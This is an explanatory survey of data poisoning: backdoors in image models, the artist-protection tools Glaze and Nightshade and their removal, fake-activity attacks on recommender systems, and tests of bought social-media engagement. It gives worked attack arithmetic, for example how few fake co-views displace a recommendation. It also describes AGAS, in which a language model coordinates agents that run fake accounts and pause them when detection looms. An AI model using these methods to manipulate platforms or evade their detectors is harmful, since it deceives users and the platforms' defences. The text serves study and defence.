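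Filters and other defences weaken a backdoor more often than they eliminate it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) used BadNets-style triggers on CIFAR-10 but chose carefully which pictures to poison. With 50 of 50,000 pictures poisoned, the trigger worked 91.8% of the time on an undefended network. After each of three standard defences, it worked between 18.7% and 27.4% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

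According to *BackdoorBench*, a filter that removes suspicious samples tends to miss more poisoned ones when the training set contains more of them. But retraining the model on clean images can work better against a heavily poisoned model than a lightly poisoned one. An attacker who changes the amount of poison to evade one defence may therefore make the other more effective, which is a reason to use both.

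Data filters cannot catch an attacker who edits the model's weights directly, because there are no poisoned images to find. Even when the owner finds a backdoor, removing it is difficult. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove one completely, with certainty and without harming the model's normal performance. They recommend checking where data and models come from, as well as scanning and monitoring them.

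### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some people poison training data to protect their work. Anyone with a few of an illustrator's pictures can train an image generator to imitate that illustrator's style. Glaze, a free program that researchers released in March 2023, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains that Glaze redraws the picture in a very different style, then alters the original until its features resemble those of the redrawn version, with a penalty for changes that people would notice. This calculation resembles the clean-label formula. A generator trained on the altered picture should learn the wrong style.

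Nightshade, from the same team, tries to damage the generator itself. Its altered pictures match their captions when a person looks at them, but a model detects features of something else. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a deterrent. Websites can ask companies not to collect their pictures, but nothing forces companies to comply. Companies have more reason to comply if ignoring the request might spoil an expensive model. The tool needs few samples, so it could work even if a company collects only a small share of the altered pictures.

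Critics doubt that the protection lasts. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title after testing Glaze at its highest setting and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Other researchers have cleaned protected pictures by adding noise and then restoring them with an image generator. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents its own cleaning method, notes that the Glaze team responded to such attacks with version 2.1, which the team described as more resistant.

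*Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledged some of these limits. It warns that imitators can use older, unprotected pictures and that future methods may overcome the protection. Supporters can reply that a free tool that stops casual imitators is still useful. But artists who trust it may post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

LightShed, which appeared in 2025, attacks both tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. A network suppresses the picture's ordinary content and amplifies any regular pattern of alterations. It then reports how confident it is that the picture is protected, estimates the alteration δ, and subtracts the estimate from the picture:

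x_clean = x − δ̂.

The subtraction undermines one of the best arguments for Nightshade. Its creators had argued that even a perfect detector would serve artists, because a company that filtered out every altered picture would not be training on their work, as the artists had asked. But a company that can clean the pictures has no reason to leave them out. The artists can respond with a new version, as the Glaze team did in 2024, but it will protect only the pictures they post from then on. Anyone who saved earlier pictures can clean them whenever a better tool appears.

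## Fake activity that steers recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the videos, products or songs that a website shows to each visitor. They learn from what visitors do, so anyone who watches a video or rates a product adds to the training data. This makes their training data much easier for an attacker to reach than an image dataset, where poisoning requires getting altered pictures into the dataset, for instance by buying expired web addresses.

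### Counting pairs and learning vectors

The simpler kind of recommender counts how often people view two items in the same visit. If many people who watch a video about sourdough then watch one about ovens, the website lists the oven video beside the sourdough video. Researchers call these joint views co-visitations, and shoppers see the resulting list labeled "People who viewed this also viewed".

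The other kind starts from a large table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating or click wherever a user has dealt with an item. Most of the table is empty, and the recommender's job is to guess what belongs in the gaps. Matrix factorisation gives each user a short list of numbers, u, and each item another, v, and predicts

rating = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d.

Training adjusts both sets of numbers to bring the predictions close to the recorded ratings, with a small penalty on large values. Suppose the lists have two numbers each. A user with the vector (2, 0) gets a score of 1.6 for a headband at (0.8, 0.1) and 0.2 for a political campaign hat at (0.1, 0.9), so the shop recommends the headband. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for, though the first might turn out to reflect an interest in sport.

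Newer recommenders replace the multiplication with neural networks, but many still learn vectors from the same table. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that industrial systems still rely mainly on such methods, despite the interest in recommenders built on language models.

Both kinds need fresh data. A recommender that stopped learning last year could not recommend this year's products, because it would have no clicks on them. A shop also can't restrict its training data to trusted people, since it wants to know what the public likes.

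### Three fake views beside a popular video

The first thorough study of attacks on co-visitation recommenders appeared in 2017. Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, used a formula that Google engineers had published in a description of YouTube's recommender:

similarity of i and j = (joint views of i and j) ÷ (views of i × views of j).

The list beside a video shows the videos most similar to it. Dividing by the view counts stops the most popular videos from appearing beside every video, but it also favors videos that hardly anyone has watched.

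Suppose video A has 10,000 views. The last place in its list belongs to a rival with 50,000 views, of which 200 are joint views with A. An attacker wants that place for a target video that has 500 views and no joint views with A. Each fake joint view adds one to the views of A, to the views of the target and to their joint views. The views of A appear in both similarities and cancel out, so after m fake joint views the target overtakes the rival if

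m ÷ (500 + m) > 200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.004.

Two fake joint views give 0.00398, which is slightly too low, but three give 0.00596, which is enough to displace a video that 200 real people watched along with A.

YouTube's published method guarded against this by excluding videos with too few views. If the minimum is 1,000, the attacker needs 500 fake joint views instead of three. But the minimum applies to the target's total views, so the attacker can spread those 500 joint views across 100 videos like A, with five for each. Each pair then has a ratio of 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005, which beats the rival's 0.004 and puts the target in 100 lists instead of one.

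The number of fake joint views needed also depends on the formula. Amazon's published method divides the number of joint views by the square root of the product of the two items' view counts, which favours obscure items less. Without a minimum, the target in this example would need 21 fake joint views.

An attacker with a limited number of fake views also has to decide where to spend them. Yang and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem:

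maximise the sum of a_j p_j, while the sum of a_j m_j stays within the budget.

Here a_j is 1 if the attacker attacks video j and 0 otherwise, p_j is the chance that a random visitor watches j, and m_j is the number of fake joint views needed to enter j's list. A video with 9,000 views that needs 30 fake views gives more exposure per fake view than one with 50,000 views that needs 500. In simulations, this method gave the target more exposure than attacking the most popular videos or random ones.

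Outsiders cannot see the joint view counts, so they have to estimate m_j. They can usually see the recommendation lists, and on YouTube they could also see how many views each video had. In the simulations, attackers who saw only the lists achieved almost a third of the effect that an insider with full knowledge could.

The same method can push an item out of a list. The attacker can't delete real joint views, so they have to promote lower-ranked items until these overtake it. This takes more fake views than promoting one item, because the attacker has to promote several.

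### The live tests of 2017 and the proposed defences

Yang and colleagues tried the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. On YouTube, a single computer produced about 2,400 fake joint views every 12 hours for three weeks, roughly 100,000 in all. By the end, each of the 20 promoted videos appeared, on average, in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. The team succeeded with more than half of the lists it tried to enter.

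Those 200 or so videos had over 600,000 views between them before the attack. The team could not measure how many people saw the promoted videos or clicked on them. The team also avoided the most popular videos, because targeting them would have taken more computing power than it had.

The attack also worked on the other sites, though less well. eBay hides its view counts, so the team had to estimate them and wasted some fake views when the estimates were wrong. On Yelp, each promoted restaurant entered the lists of more than 20 others, but some listed restaurants seemed impossible to displace, perhaps because they had paid for their places. On LinkedIn, the average gain was about 15 lists.

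These results apply to websites as they were about ten years ago. By the time the paper appeared, Google researchers had described a more complex deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it.

The researchers proposed several defences. Showing view counts as ranges instead of exact numbers makes it harder to calculate how many fake views each list requires. In the simulations, ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the effect of the attack by about 40%. CAPTCHAs would slow the attacker down, although software and paid workers can solve many of them. A website could also look for obscure items whose joint views suddenly jump, but the researchers had no dated viewing records to test this on.

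Another proposal is to give more weight to registered users and limit how many joint views each can add for any pair of items. The limit alone may not achieve much, because five accounts in the toy example could each watch the target alongside 100 different videos, which would produce all 500 views without exceeding one joint view per pair. The website would also have to stop counting repeated views of the target by the same account.

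### What a fake account rates

Matrix factorisation learns from the histories of individual users, so attackers create fake users with invented histories. Researchers have studied this practice, shilling, since the early 2000s. A typical shilling profile has three parts. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants to promote a mediocre pair of headphones, which might lead to a profile like this:

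| Part of the profile | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target item | The headphones, rated five stars | The product to promote |
| Selected items | Best-selling phones and speakers, rated highly | Links the target to what its intended buyers like |
| Filler items | A kettle, a novel and a pair of socks, with ordinary ratings | Makes the account look like a real customer |

The oldest attacks use simple rules. A random attack has only filler items, chosen by chance, while a bandwagon attack uses the most popular products as its selected items. Later attacks use two-level optimisation, as in image poisoning, to find the ratings that would move the target most after retraining. The newest use generative models to imitate real customers' histories. According to Qiao and colleagues, optimised profiles tend to look abnormal, and some generators produce near-copies of the same profile, which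 makes the fakes easier to find.

Researchers usually measure success with the hit rate at K:

HR@K = real users with the target among their top K recommendations ÷ real users tested.

If a shop shows 20 products to each of 1,000 customers, and three customers see the headphones, the hit rate at 20 is 0.3%. The hit rate is the same whether the headphones come first or twentieth, so some papers also report a score that gives a target full credit in first place and about 0.23 in twentieth. Neither measure shows whether anyone bought the headphones.

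### A small attack with a small effect

Most earlier shilling attacks needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or at least a million accounts on a platform with 100 million users. In *IndirectAD*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this to 0.1% or less.

Their attack promotes the target through a second product, which they call the trigger item by analogy with backdoors. In the paper's example, the target is a campaign hat and the trigger is a headband. Many of the intended customers would never look at the hat but might well like the headband, so the attacker's fake users interact with both. Training then moves the two items' vectors closer together. If the hat in the earlier example moves from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.8), its score for the user at (2, 0) rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

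To choose the trigger item, the attacker trains a surrogate recommender on public data. For each candidate, the attacker runs one round of an ordinary promotion attack on the surrogate and measures how much progress the attack makes. The product easiest to promote becomes the trigger item. The attacker then adjusts the fake users' other interactions to promote both products at once.

The researchers tested IndirectAD on a public collection of Amazon book reviews with about 22,000 users and 21,000 books. On a neural recommender called Mult-VAE, poisoning 0.1% of the data with ten fake users raised the target book's hit rate at 20 from zero to 0.76% among a group of readers with similar tastes. An earlier attack with the same number of fake users reached 0.10%. On a form of matrix factorisation, IndirectAD reached 1.14% and the earlier attack had no effect.

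IndirectAD did eight times as well as the earlier attack on Mult-VAE, but both effects are tiny. The percentages are consistent with IndirectAD getting the book recommended to eight people in a group of 1,050, and the earlier attack to one. If so, IndirectAD's ten fake accounts put the book in the top 20 for fewer than one intended reader per account. A seller who has to pay for accounts might do better to buy an advertisement. The effect was even weaker among randomly chosen readers, because no single trigger item appeals to everyone.

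These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. On MovieLens 1M, a collection of film ratings, IndirectAD added 0.32 points to the hit rate on Mult-VAE, but the hit rate without any attack differed by 0.63 points between two measurements. The size of IndirectAD's advantage over the earlier attack is also uncertain. In a later experiment on the Amazon books, with matrix factorisation and random readers, IndirectAD reached 0.74%, little more than twice the earlier attack's 0.31%.

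The result still matters for a very large platform if the effect grows in proportion, because showing a product to 0.76% of ten million people would reach 76,000 of them. The attacker would need many thousands of accounts, though, and Wang and colleagues warn that their tests on public data are not direct evidence about commercial platforms.

### A coordinated group of AI agents

Fake users in older attacks follow a plan fixed in advance. Websites increasingly let AI agents rate products, write reviews and make purchases for their owners, so an attacker could instead use a group of agents that change their behaviour during the attack. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes such an attack, called AGAS.

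A language model acts as coordinator and directs a group of agents, each of which controls one fake account. In every round, the coordinator gives each agent one of four roles:

| Role | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Profiler | Rates a few safe items to see how the recommender reacts |
| Camouflageur | Rates ordinary filler items to build up a normal history |
| Sniper | Promotes the target |
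| Inactive | Does nothing for the round |

The attacker cannot see how the recommender works internally, but can see what it recommends to the fake accounts. If the target rises in the lists of accounts that have never rated it, the campaign is working. The coordinator also tracks what share of the agents' ratings the platform accepts. A sudden drop may mean the platform has begun to silently filter those ratings.

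The coordinator combines five equally weighted warning signs into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. One is overlap, the number of items that two agents have both rated in a round divided by the number that at least one of them has rated. If one agent rates items A, B, C and D and another rates C, D, E and F, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. When the score rises, the coordinator can slow the campaign, pause the most exposed accounts and move their tasks to accounts with cleaner histories.

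If direct ratings of the target move it up the lists, the coordinator assumes the recommender uses something like matrix factorisation and continues with direct ratings. Otherwise, it assumes the recommender is graph-based and passes information along chains of users and items. The snipers then rate items that link the target to real users with suitable tastes, much as IndirectAD uses a trigger item.

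Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS on six public datasets and 11 kinds of recommender. Against matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K, a dataset with fewer than 1,000 users, AGAS put an unpopular target item in the top ten for 4.0% of test users. The next best attack reached 1.4%, and the figure with no attack was 0.2%. On Amazon reviews, AGAS reached 1.6% and the next best attack 0.6%.

AGAS had a much smaller lead over two other agent-based attacks that used the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS had a hit rate of 4.15%, compared with 3.52% for its closest competitor. All three attacks did worse with smaller models, and AGAS fell to 2.24% with a two-billion-parameter model. The quality of the language model therefore affected the hit rate more than the choice of attack did. Coordination still helped, since AGAS led with every model tested.

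The attack is also quick to prepare. It took about 24 minutes to get a target into the top ten, while several older methods first needed hours of training. But in that experiment, the recommender responded as soon as the program retrained it. In the 2017 tests, real websites took one or two days to update their lists. At that rate, the 18 rounds that Nguyen and colleagues allow would take 18 to 36 days, which would give the platform's staff time to notice.

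### Finding the fake accounts

A shilling attack is unlikely to lower a recommender's quality enough for its owner to notice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, found that six kinds of attack on MovieLens 1M left the recommender with about 99% of its normal hit rate for films that people had chosen. The attacks changed how a few target films were recommended and left most other recommendations as they were. Defenders therefore look for the fake accounts.

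The oldest detectors use statistics about each profile. They flag an account if its ratings are far from each item's average, if it rates an unusual number of obscure products, or if its history closely resembles another account's. Group detectors look for sets of accounts that rate the same items, often at about the same time. They can catch a campaign in which no single account looks odd, because the attacker needs many accounts to rate one target.

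SemanticShield, a system by Li and colleagues, adds a language model to statistical screening. It first uses statistics that take little computation to pick out accounts that closely resemble another account or concentrate on unpopular items. A language model then checks the titles and descriptions of everything those accounts have rated and assesses whether one person could plausibly have chosen them. An account that rates children's cartoons, violent horror films and one obscure documentary might pass a statistical test but still be flagged by the model. The researchers trained a small model for this second step by rewarding correct verdicts and penalising missed fakes more heavily than false alarms.

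They tested detectors on MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 real users and about 60 fake ones (1% as many). The table converts the detectors' average rates over six attacks into numbers of accounts.

| Detector | What it examines | Fakes caught, of 60 | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Profile statistics | 13 | 1,014 |
| GAGE | Group behaviour | 24 | 1,502 |
| DGA-MFCA | Group behaviour | 35 | 608 |
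| CBS | Spread of suspicion between linked accounts | 57 | 96 |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained for the task | Item descriptions | 56 | 43 |
| SemanticShield | Item descriptions | 60 | 4 |

Fake accounts are rare, so false alarms matter, as they do in scans for backdoored models. CBS catches 95% of fake accounts, but most of the accounts it flags belong to real people. SemanticShield makes few such mistakes, and it did almost as well against two attacks that were not in its training data. However, neither those two attacks nor the six it trained on used language models to choose what each account rates.

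AGAS would be a harder test for SemanticShield, but neither paper includes that test. SemanticShield appeared a year before AGAS, and the five detectors that Nguyen and colleagues used rely on statistics and group behaviour. An attacker could presumably also use a language model to write histories that look plausible to SemanticShield's. AGAS also avoids some of the patterns that SemanticShield's first stage looks for, such as close similarity between accounts, and accounts that pass the first stage never reach the language model.

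Detection figures reported by an attack's designers need careful reading. Nguyen and colleagues report that the five detectors classified accounts correctly only 33% to 40% of the time under AGAS, compared with at least 75% under three other attacks. On a yes-or-no question, reversing every answer from a detector that is right 38% of the time would make it right 62% of the time.

The same oddity appears in the tests of IndirectAD. One detector had an AUC of at most 0.22, where guessing gives 0.5, so it usually ranked real users as more suspicious than fake ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, because the fake users differed from real ones in the opposite direction from the one the detector was designed to flag. A platform that noticed this could adjust its detector, although the attacker could then adjust too.

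IndirectAD also leaves its own trace, because every fake user has rated both the trigger item and the target. A simple detector that checks which pairs of items appear together reached an AUC of 0.72. When only 30% of the fake users rated both items, the attack was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.61, but also less effective, with the hit rate falling from 0.74% to 0.40%.

### Old datasets and live platforms

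Apart from the 2017 tests, all of these results come from recommenders that researchers trained on their own computers with public data. Much of the data is old. The Netflix ratings come from a contest in the 2000s, and the MovieLens 1M users joined in 2000. These datasets let researchers compare attacks under identical conditions, but they leave out much of what would happen on a real website.

Experiments can favour the attacker by leaving out a real platform's defences. In an experiment, adding a thousand fake users takes one line of code. A real platform may ask for a phone number, block accounts that behave like programs, give new accounts less weight, or delete fake users' ratings before the next training run. For example, Yang and colleagues discovered only by testing that eBay gave far more weight to views from registered users than to those from anonymous visitors.

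Other omissions may make an attack look weaker than it is. If a promoted video attracts real viewers, their views count too, and the video may keep rising after the attacker stops. A fixed dataset can't show this, because the people in it never see the new recommendations. So a hit rate measured on such a dataset could be too high or too low, and nobody outside the platforms can tell which.

Live tests would settle the matter but raise other problems. Yang and colleagues changed what real people saw without asking them, and may have drawn some visitors away from other sellers. They kept the experiment small and told the companies about it. A platform could run the same test on a separate copy of its recommender with current data, and no customer would notice. If any platform has done so, it has not published the results.

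### Fans, protesters and attackers

Real people also coordinate to influence recommenders. Fans of the Brazilian singer Anitta organised their listening to help a song reach the top of Spotify's global chart. Players angry with a games company post waves of bad reviews. In 2024, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who reorder their playlists to help a little-known artist. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) reports that fans in that study who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could greatly increase how often the system recommended the artist.

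The fans' playlists give the recommender data similar to IndirectAD's fake profiles, because both place a chosen item next to others so that training will link them. But the fans are real people who like the artist, and each has one account. They want to hear the artists on their playlists, though they wouldn't naturally listen in that order.

De Toni and colleagues studied a more hostile kind of coordination in a recommender with a filter that learns from a "Not Interested" button. The filter predicts how likely each user is to flag each video and removes videos for which that probability is above a threshold. The platform uses a sample of users to set the threshold so that flagged videos make up at most a chosen share, α, of the average user's recommendations.

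A group can distort the threshold by flagging videos that the filter considers harmless. These are the last videos the filter would remove, so the platform has to tighten the threshold for everybody to get the average back under the limit. If K of the Q users in the sample belong to the group, and they flag a share r of what they see, the researchers proved that

expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else ≤ max(0, α − r × K ÷ (Q + 1)).

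If the limit is 3% and 40 people in a sample of 4,000 flag everything, the filter has to hold everyone else to about 2%. Other users see fewer unwanted videos than the platform promised, but they also lose many videos they would have enjoyed. The platform fills the gaps with videos those users have already watched without complaint.

The researchers simulated this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where the average user flags about one video in 50,000. Because honest flags are rare, a few determined people can have a large effect. A group of 40, or 1% of the sample, could reduce the quality of other people's rankings by up to 20% by flagging only 1% of the videos they saw. In the worst simulations, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats.

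That worst case requires the group to know the filter's hidden predictions, and groups that used visible clues did less damage. In one comparison, a group accounted for 0.2% of the sample and flagged a tenth of the videos it saw. It lowered quality by about 10% when it used the hidden predictions, but only by about 2% when it flagged the most-liked videos. No group could suppress a chosen category of video, because the threshold depends on how many videos people flag, not on what the videos are about.

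People who flag many videos in good faith can have the same effect as a hostile group, and the filter cannot distinguish the two because the data does not record motives. Any distinction between manipulation and legitimate collective action therefore has to be based on something other than motive.

Fake accounts are the clearest case of fake activity, because they represent people who do not exist and let one attacker count many times. People paid to click are harder to classify, because they are real but do not hold the opinion they express. Fans and protesters are real and at least partly sincere, and whether their coordination is fair depends on what the signal is for. Organising them is normal if a "like" works as a vote, but if it is meant to measure what people enjoy unprompted, a campaign distorts the measurement even when every participant is sincere.

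The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of intentional manipulation, including coordinated or automated activity, but leaves them some judgement over which campaigns count as manipulation.

A platform can avoid part of the problem by limiting how much one user's signals affect other users' recommendations. De Toni and colleagues gave each user a threshold based only on that user's own flags. Under the strongest attack, this removed about 99% of the repeated videos and improved the rankings, while keeping unwanted videos under the limit. This approach also takes influence away from people with good reasons to act together. If a thousand users flagged a cruel video, each would remove it only from their own recommendations, and they would have to report it to the platform's moderators to protect anyone else.

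## A yearly test of bought engagement on social platforms

A platform can protect its recommendations by deleting fake accounts and their activity before they have much effect. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command, tests how well platforms do this. It buys fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for its own posts and records how much of it survives. The centre has run six rounds since 2019. It calls the test a red-team experiment, though it contacts the platforms about the results only at the end. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025.

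### The market for fake engagement

Sellers are easy to find with a search engine. hack.lu's *Fake Likes, Real Risks* (2025) examines 881 web shops that offer likes and followers to customers in the EU. According to *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (Bay, Dek and colleagues, 2020), the sellers that the centre used in 2020 offered discounts, money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support, and one claimed more than 190,000 regular customers.

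Sellers need a steady supply of accounts, and many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message. Other businesses sell these confirmations in bulk, and the University of Cambridge publishes an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) cites this research and gives average prices of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. At the Amazon price, confirmations for the ten fake users in the IndirectAD experiment would have cost $1.20.

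Most customers promote cryptocurrency schemes, shops or themselves. The centre can see this because the accounts that liked its posts are also used for other buyers. In 2025, some of these accounts spread political material as well, including praise of China's armed forces on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok.

Nobody knows how large the market is. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced the centre's ten cryptocurrency payments, one to each seller, but could link only four to an address that a seller controlled. The busiest of these addresses had received about $265,000 in 26 months, and the next about $124,000. These are minimum figures for the two sellers' income, since a seller can open any number of addresses. In *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023) thought the industry might be worth a billion dollars, but said they lacked the data to know. They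 calculated only one value, €1.9 million for fake followers that TikTok had removed in three months.

### Twenty-eight accounts and 126 posts

The researchers registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms: Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. They published 126 non-political posts, some of them AI-generated, and bought engagement from ten sellers. The sellers delivered followers as well as 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The researchers identified 30,011 fake accounts from this activity.

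The cost of these purchases is uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the price of the ordinary engagement in one place and as the price of a separate advertising test in another. The two parts of the advertising test cost €130 and €121, so €252 is probably the price of that test. The ten payments that the Latvian investigators traced came to about $230, and the ordinary engagement may have cost roughly that much.

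The centre judges each platform on seven measures:

| Measure | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Blocking new accounts | How easily they can register fake accounts, and what ready-made ones cost |
| Removing accounts | Share of the identified fake accounts gone after five weeks |
| Removing engagement | Share of the bought engagement still in place after four weeks |
| Price | Cost of a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers |
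| Speed | Share of each order that arrives within 72 hours |
| Response to reports | Share of reported fake accounts gone five days later |
| Openness | What the platform publishes, and whether it answers the centre's questions |

The researchers score each measure out of ten and add up the scores, but the total can be misleading. In 2025, X removed more of the fake engagement than any other platform, but its total fell slightly, partly because it published no new data and acted on few reports.

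### What the platforms removed

The table compares the 2025 results with those from the previous round, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) reported under the same title, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement left, 2024 | Engagement left, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 50% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
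| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% | almost 100% | 83% or 68% |

In 2025, the platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts. This average weights every platform equally, so it does not mean that they removed half of the 30,011 accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compare it with 13% in 2024, but the centre reported 15% at the time. The lower figure seems to come from adding up the percentages for six platforms and dividing by seven, and the same error would explain their averages for 2021 and 2022. For the six platforms tested in both years, the average rose from 15% to 50%.

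Much of that rise comes from VKontakte, but the average for the other five platforms still improved from 18% to 40%. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the platforms, because the researchers used ten sellers instead of six and waited five weeks instead of four before checking the accounts. If the new sellers used cruder accounts, every platform would look better.

VKontakte's 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because 70% of the fake engagement was still in place after four weeks. Bay, Fredheim and colleagues had already noticed this in an earlier round, described in *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (2022). When VKontakte removed an account, it changed the profile picture beside the account's comments but left the comments up, so users still saw the inflated numbers. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts but none of the engagement.

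TikTok removed hardly any accounts but did remove some of the engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give the share that remained as 83.13% in their text and 68.13% in a table, so TikTok removed either about 17% or about 32%, compared with almost none in 2024. They rank TikTok among the weaker platforms in the text, which fits the 83.13% figure, but nothing else shows which figure is correct. The trade news site PPC Land repeats 83.13% without mentioning the other figure.

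The share left after four weeks depends on the sellers as well as the platforms. In 2020, Facebook sometimes removed as much as 90% of the fake views on a post, and the sellers then replaced them. A count at the end does not show whether the platform missed the fake engagement or removed it and the seller replaced it.

### Registration, price, speed and reports

Registering accounts by hand was easiest on Bluesky, which raised no obstacles, while Facebook blocked new accounts and YouTube required extra phone checks. When the researchers used a program to register accounts, Bluesky and Facebook suspended them at once, but the program worked on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram. Ready-made Instagram accounts cost less than one cent each, while VKontakte accounts cost about 72 cents.

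The centre treats high prices as a sign of good protection, because a seller who keeps losing accounts has to replace them and charge more. According to PPC Land, the standard basket cost about €12 on X and YouTube, and less than €4 on each of the other platforms. But a high basket price can hide weak protection against one kind of bought engagement. X was the most expensive platform overall, yet €10 bought about 156,000 views there.

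Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the engagement within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. The researchers interpret slower delivery as a sign that platforms are resisting manipulation, since sellers release engagement gradually when a platform is likely to notice a sudden burst. But gradual delivery also helps sellers avoid detection. The delay makes it harder to influence a discussion on the same day, but does little to prevent manipulation of a video that people will still be finding a year later.

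Five weeks after the purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of its reported accounts within five days, X 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. The figures for X and VKontakte may be low partly because these platforms had already done well, so the accounts that survived long enough to be reported were presumably the hardest to detect. Platforms also delete fake accounts all the time, as Bay and colleagues pointed out in 2020, so some of the reported accounts would have disappeared anyway. Reporting only a random half of the surviving accounts would show how much difference a report makes.

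### Fake comments under paid advertisements

In 2025 the centre also tested advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The researchers bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements, except on X, where they bought an ordinary account and set it up themselves. Their campaigns cost €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then spent €121 on fake comments for the same posts.

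After 72 hours, Instagram had more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers ordered. About a quarter of the ordered comments had arrived on X and a fifth on YouTube, but less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok had removed only 4% of the fake accounts behind ordinary engagement, so a platform that does badly in one part of the test may do well in another.

### The researchers' limits and the platforms' replies

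In 2020, Bay and colleagues ruled out buying engagement for posts in real political arguments because it would interfere with genuine discussion. The researchers use their own accounts and trivial subjects, watch for real people joining in, and keep their spending low. They made one exception in the 2020 round, when US senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy let them buy engagement for old, non-political posts to test whether verified accounts were better protected. The researchers had a warning ready for any real user who responded.

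The advertising test fits these limits less well, because the platforms presumably showed the advertisements to real people. Every round also gives some money to the sellers, who in 2025 included two that the centre labels as Russian.

Only TikTok replied to the centre's questions about the 2025 results. It described its detection systems and cited its improved removal rate as evidence of progress. When the researchers sent it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the rest.

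In earlier rounds, platforms told the centre that they prioritise activity likely to cause harm, and that its purchases were too small to trigger their systems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a platform would handle a large campaign aimed at an election. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk reply that an attacker can split a large campaign into small orders from several sellers, and the test shows whether orders of that size get through.

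### Surviving likes and changed feeds

The test's main limitation is that it measures whether fake engagement stays on the platform, not whether it changes what real users see. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 fake likes for a post. The first leaves them on display but ignores them when it ranks posts. The second counts them for a day, which moves the post up thousands of people's feeds, and then deletes them all. After four weeks, the first platform would get the worst possible result on removal and the second the best, although only the second let the attacker change anyone's feed.

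Real platforms may resemble the first one. Fredheim and colleagues found that platforms had begun to focus less on keeping commercial manipulators out and more on limiting the spread of their posts. Twitter told the centre that the posts the centre had boosted in 2021 attracted little or no genuine engagement. This suggests that the fake activity had little effect, but trivial posts from unknown accounts might have attracted nobody anyway, and the centre had no similar posts without bought engagement for comparison.

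### What a test of rankings would need

To measure the effect on rankings, researchers could write a set of similar posts, choose half at random and buy engagement only for those. They would then calculate

effect = average real views of the boosted posts − average real views of the others,

leaving out views by the fake accounts themselves. A few posts usually attract most of the attention, so the groups would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a true difference of Δ four times out of five takes about 16 × (σ ÷ Δ)² posts in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the views. If σ is twice the average and the researchers want to detect a rise of half the average, they need 256 posts in each group. The 2025 test had 18 posts per platform.

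Outsiders also need to know how often each post appeared in people's feeds and how high up it was. In 2022, only Twitter and VKontakte showed view counts for posts other than videos, and Fredheim and colleagues urged regulators to request this information from the platforms. Researchers who run a feed themselves can collect it directly. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of academic posts that records each post's position, and reports that position strongly affected how often people liked or reposted a post.

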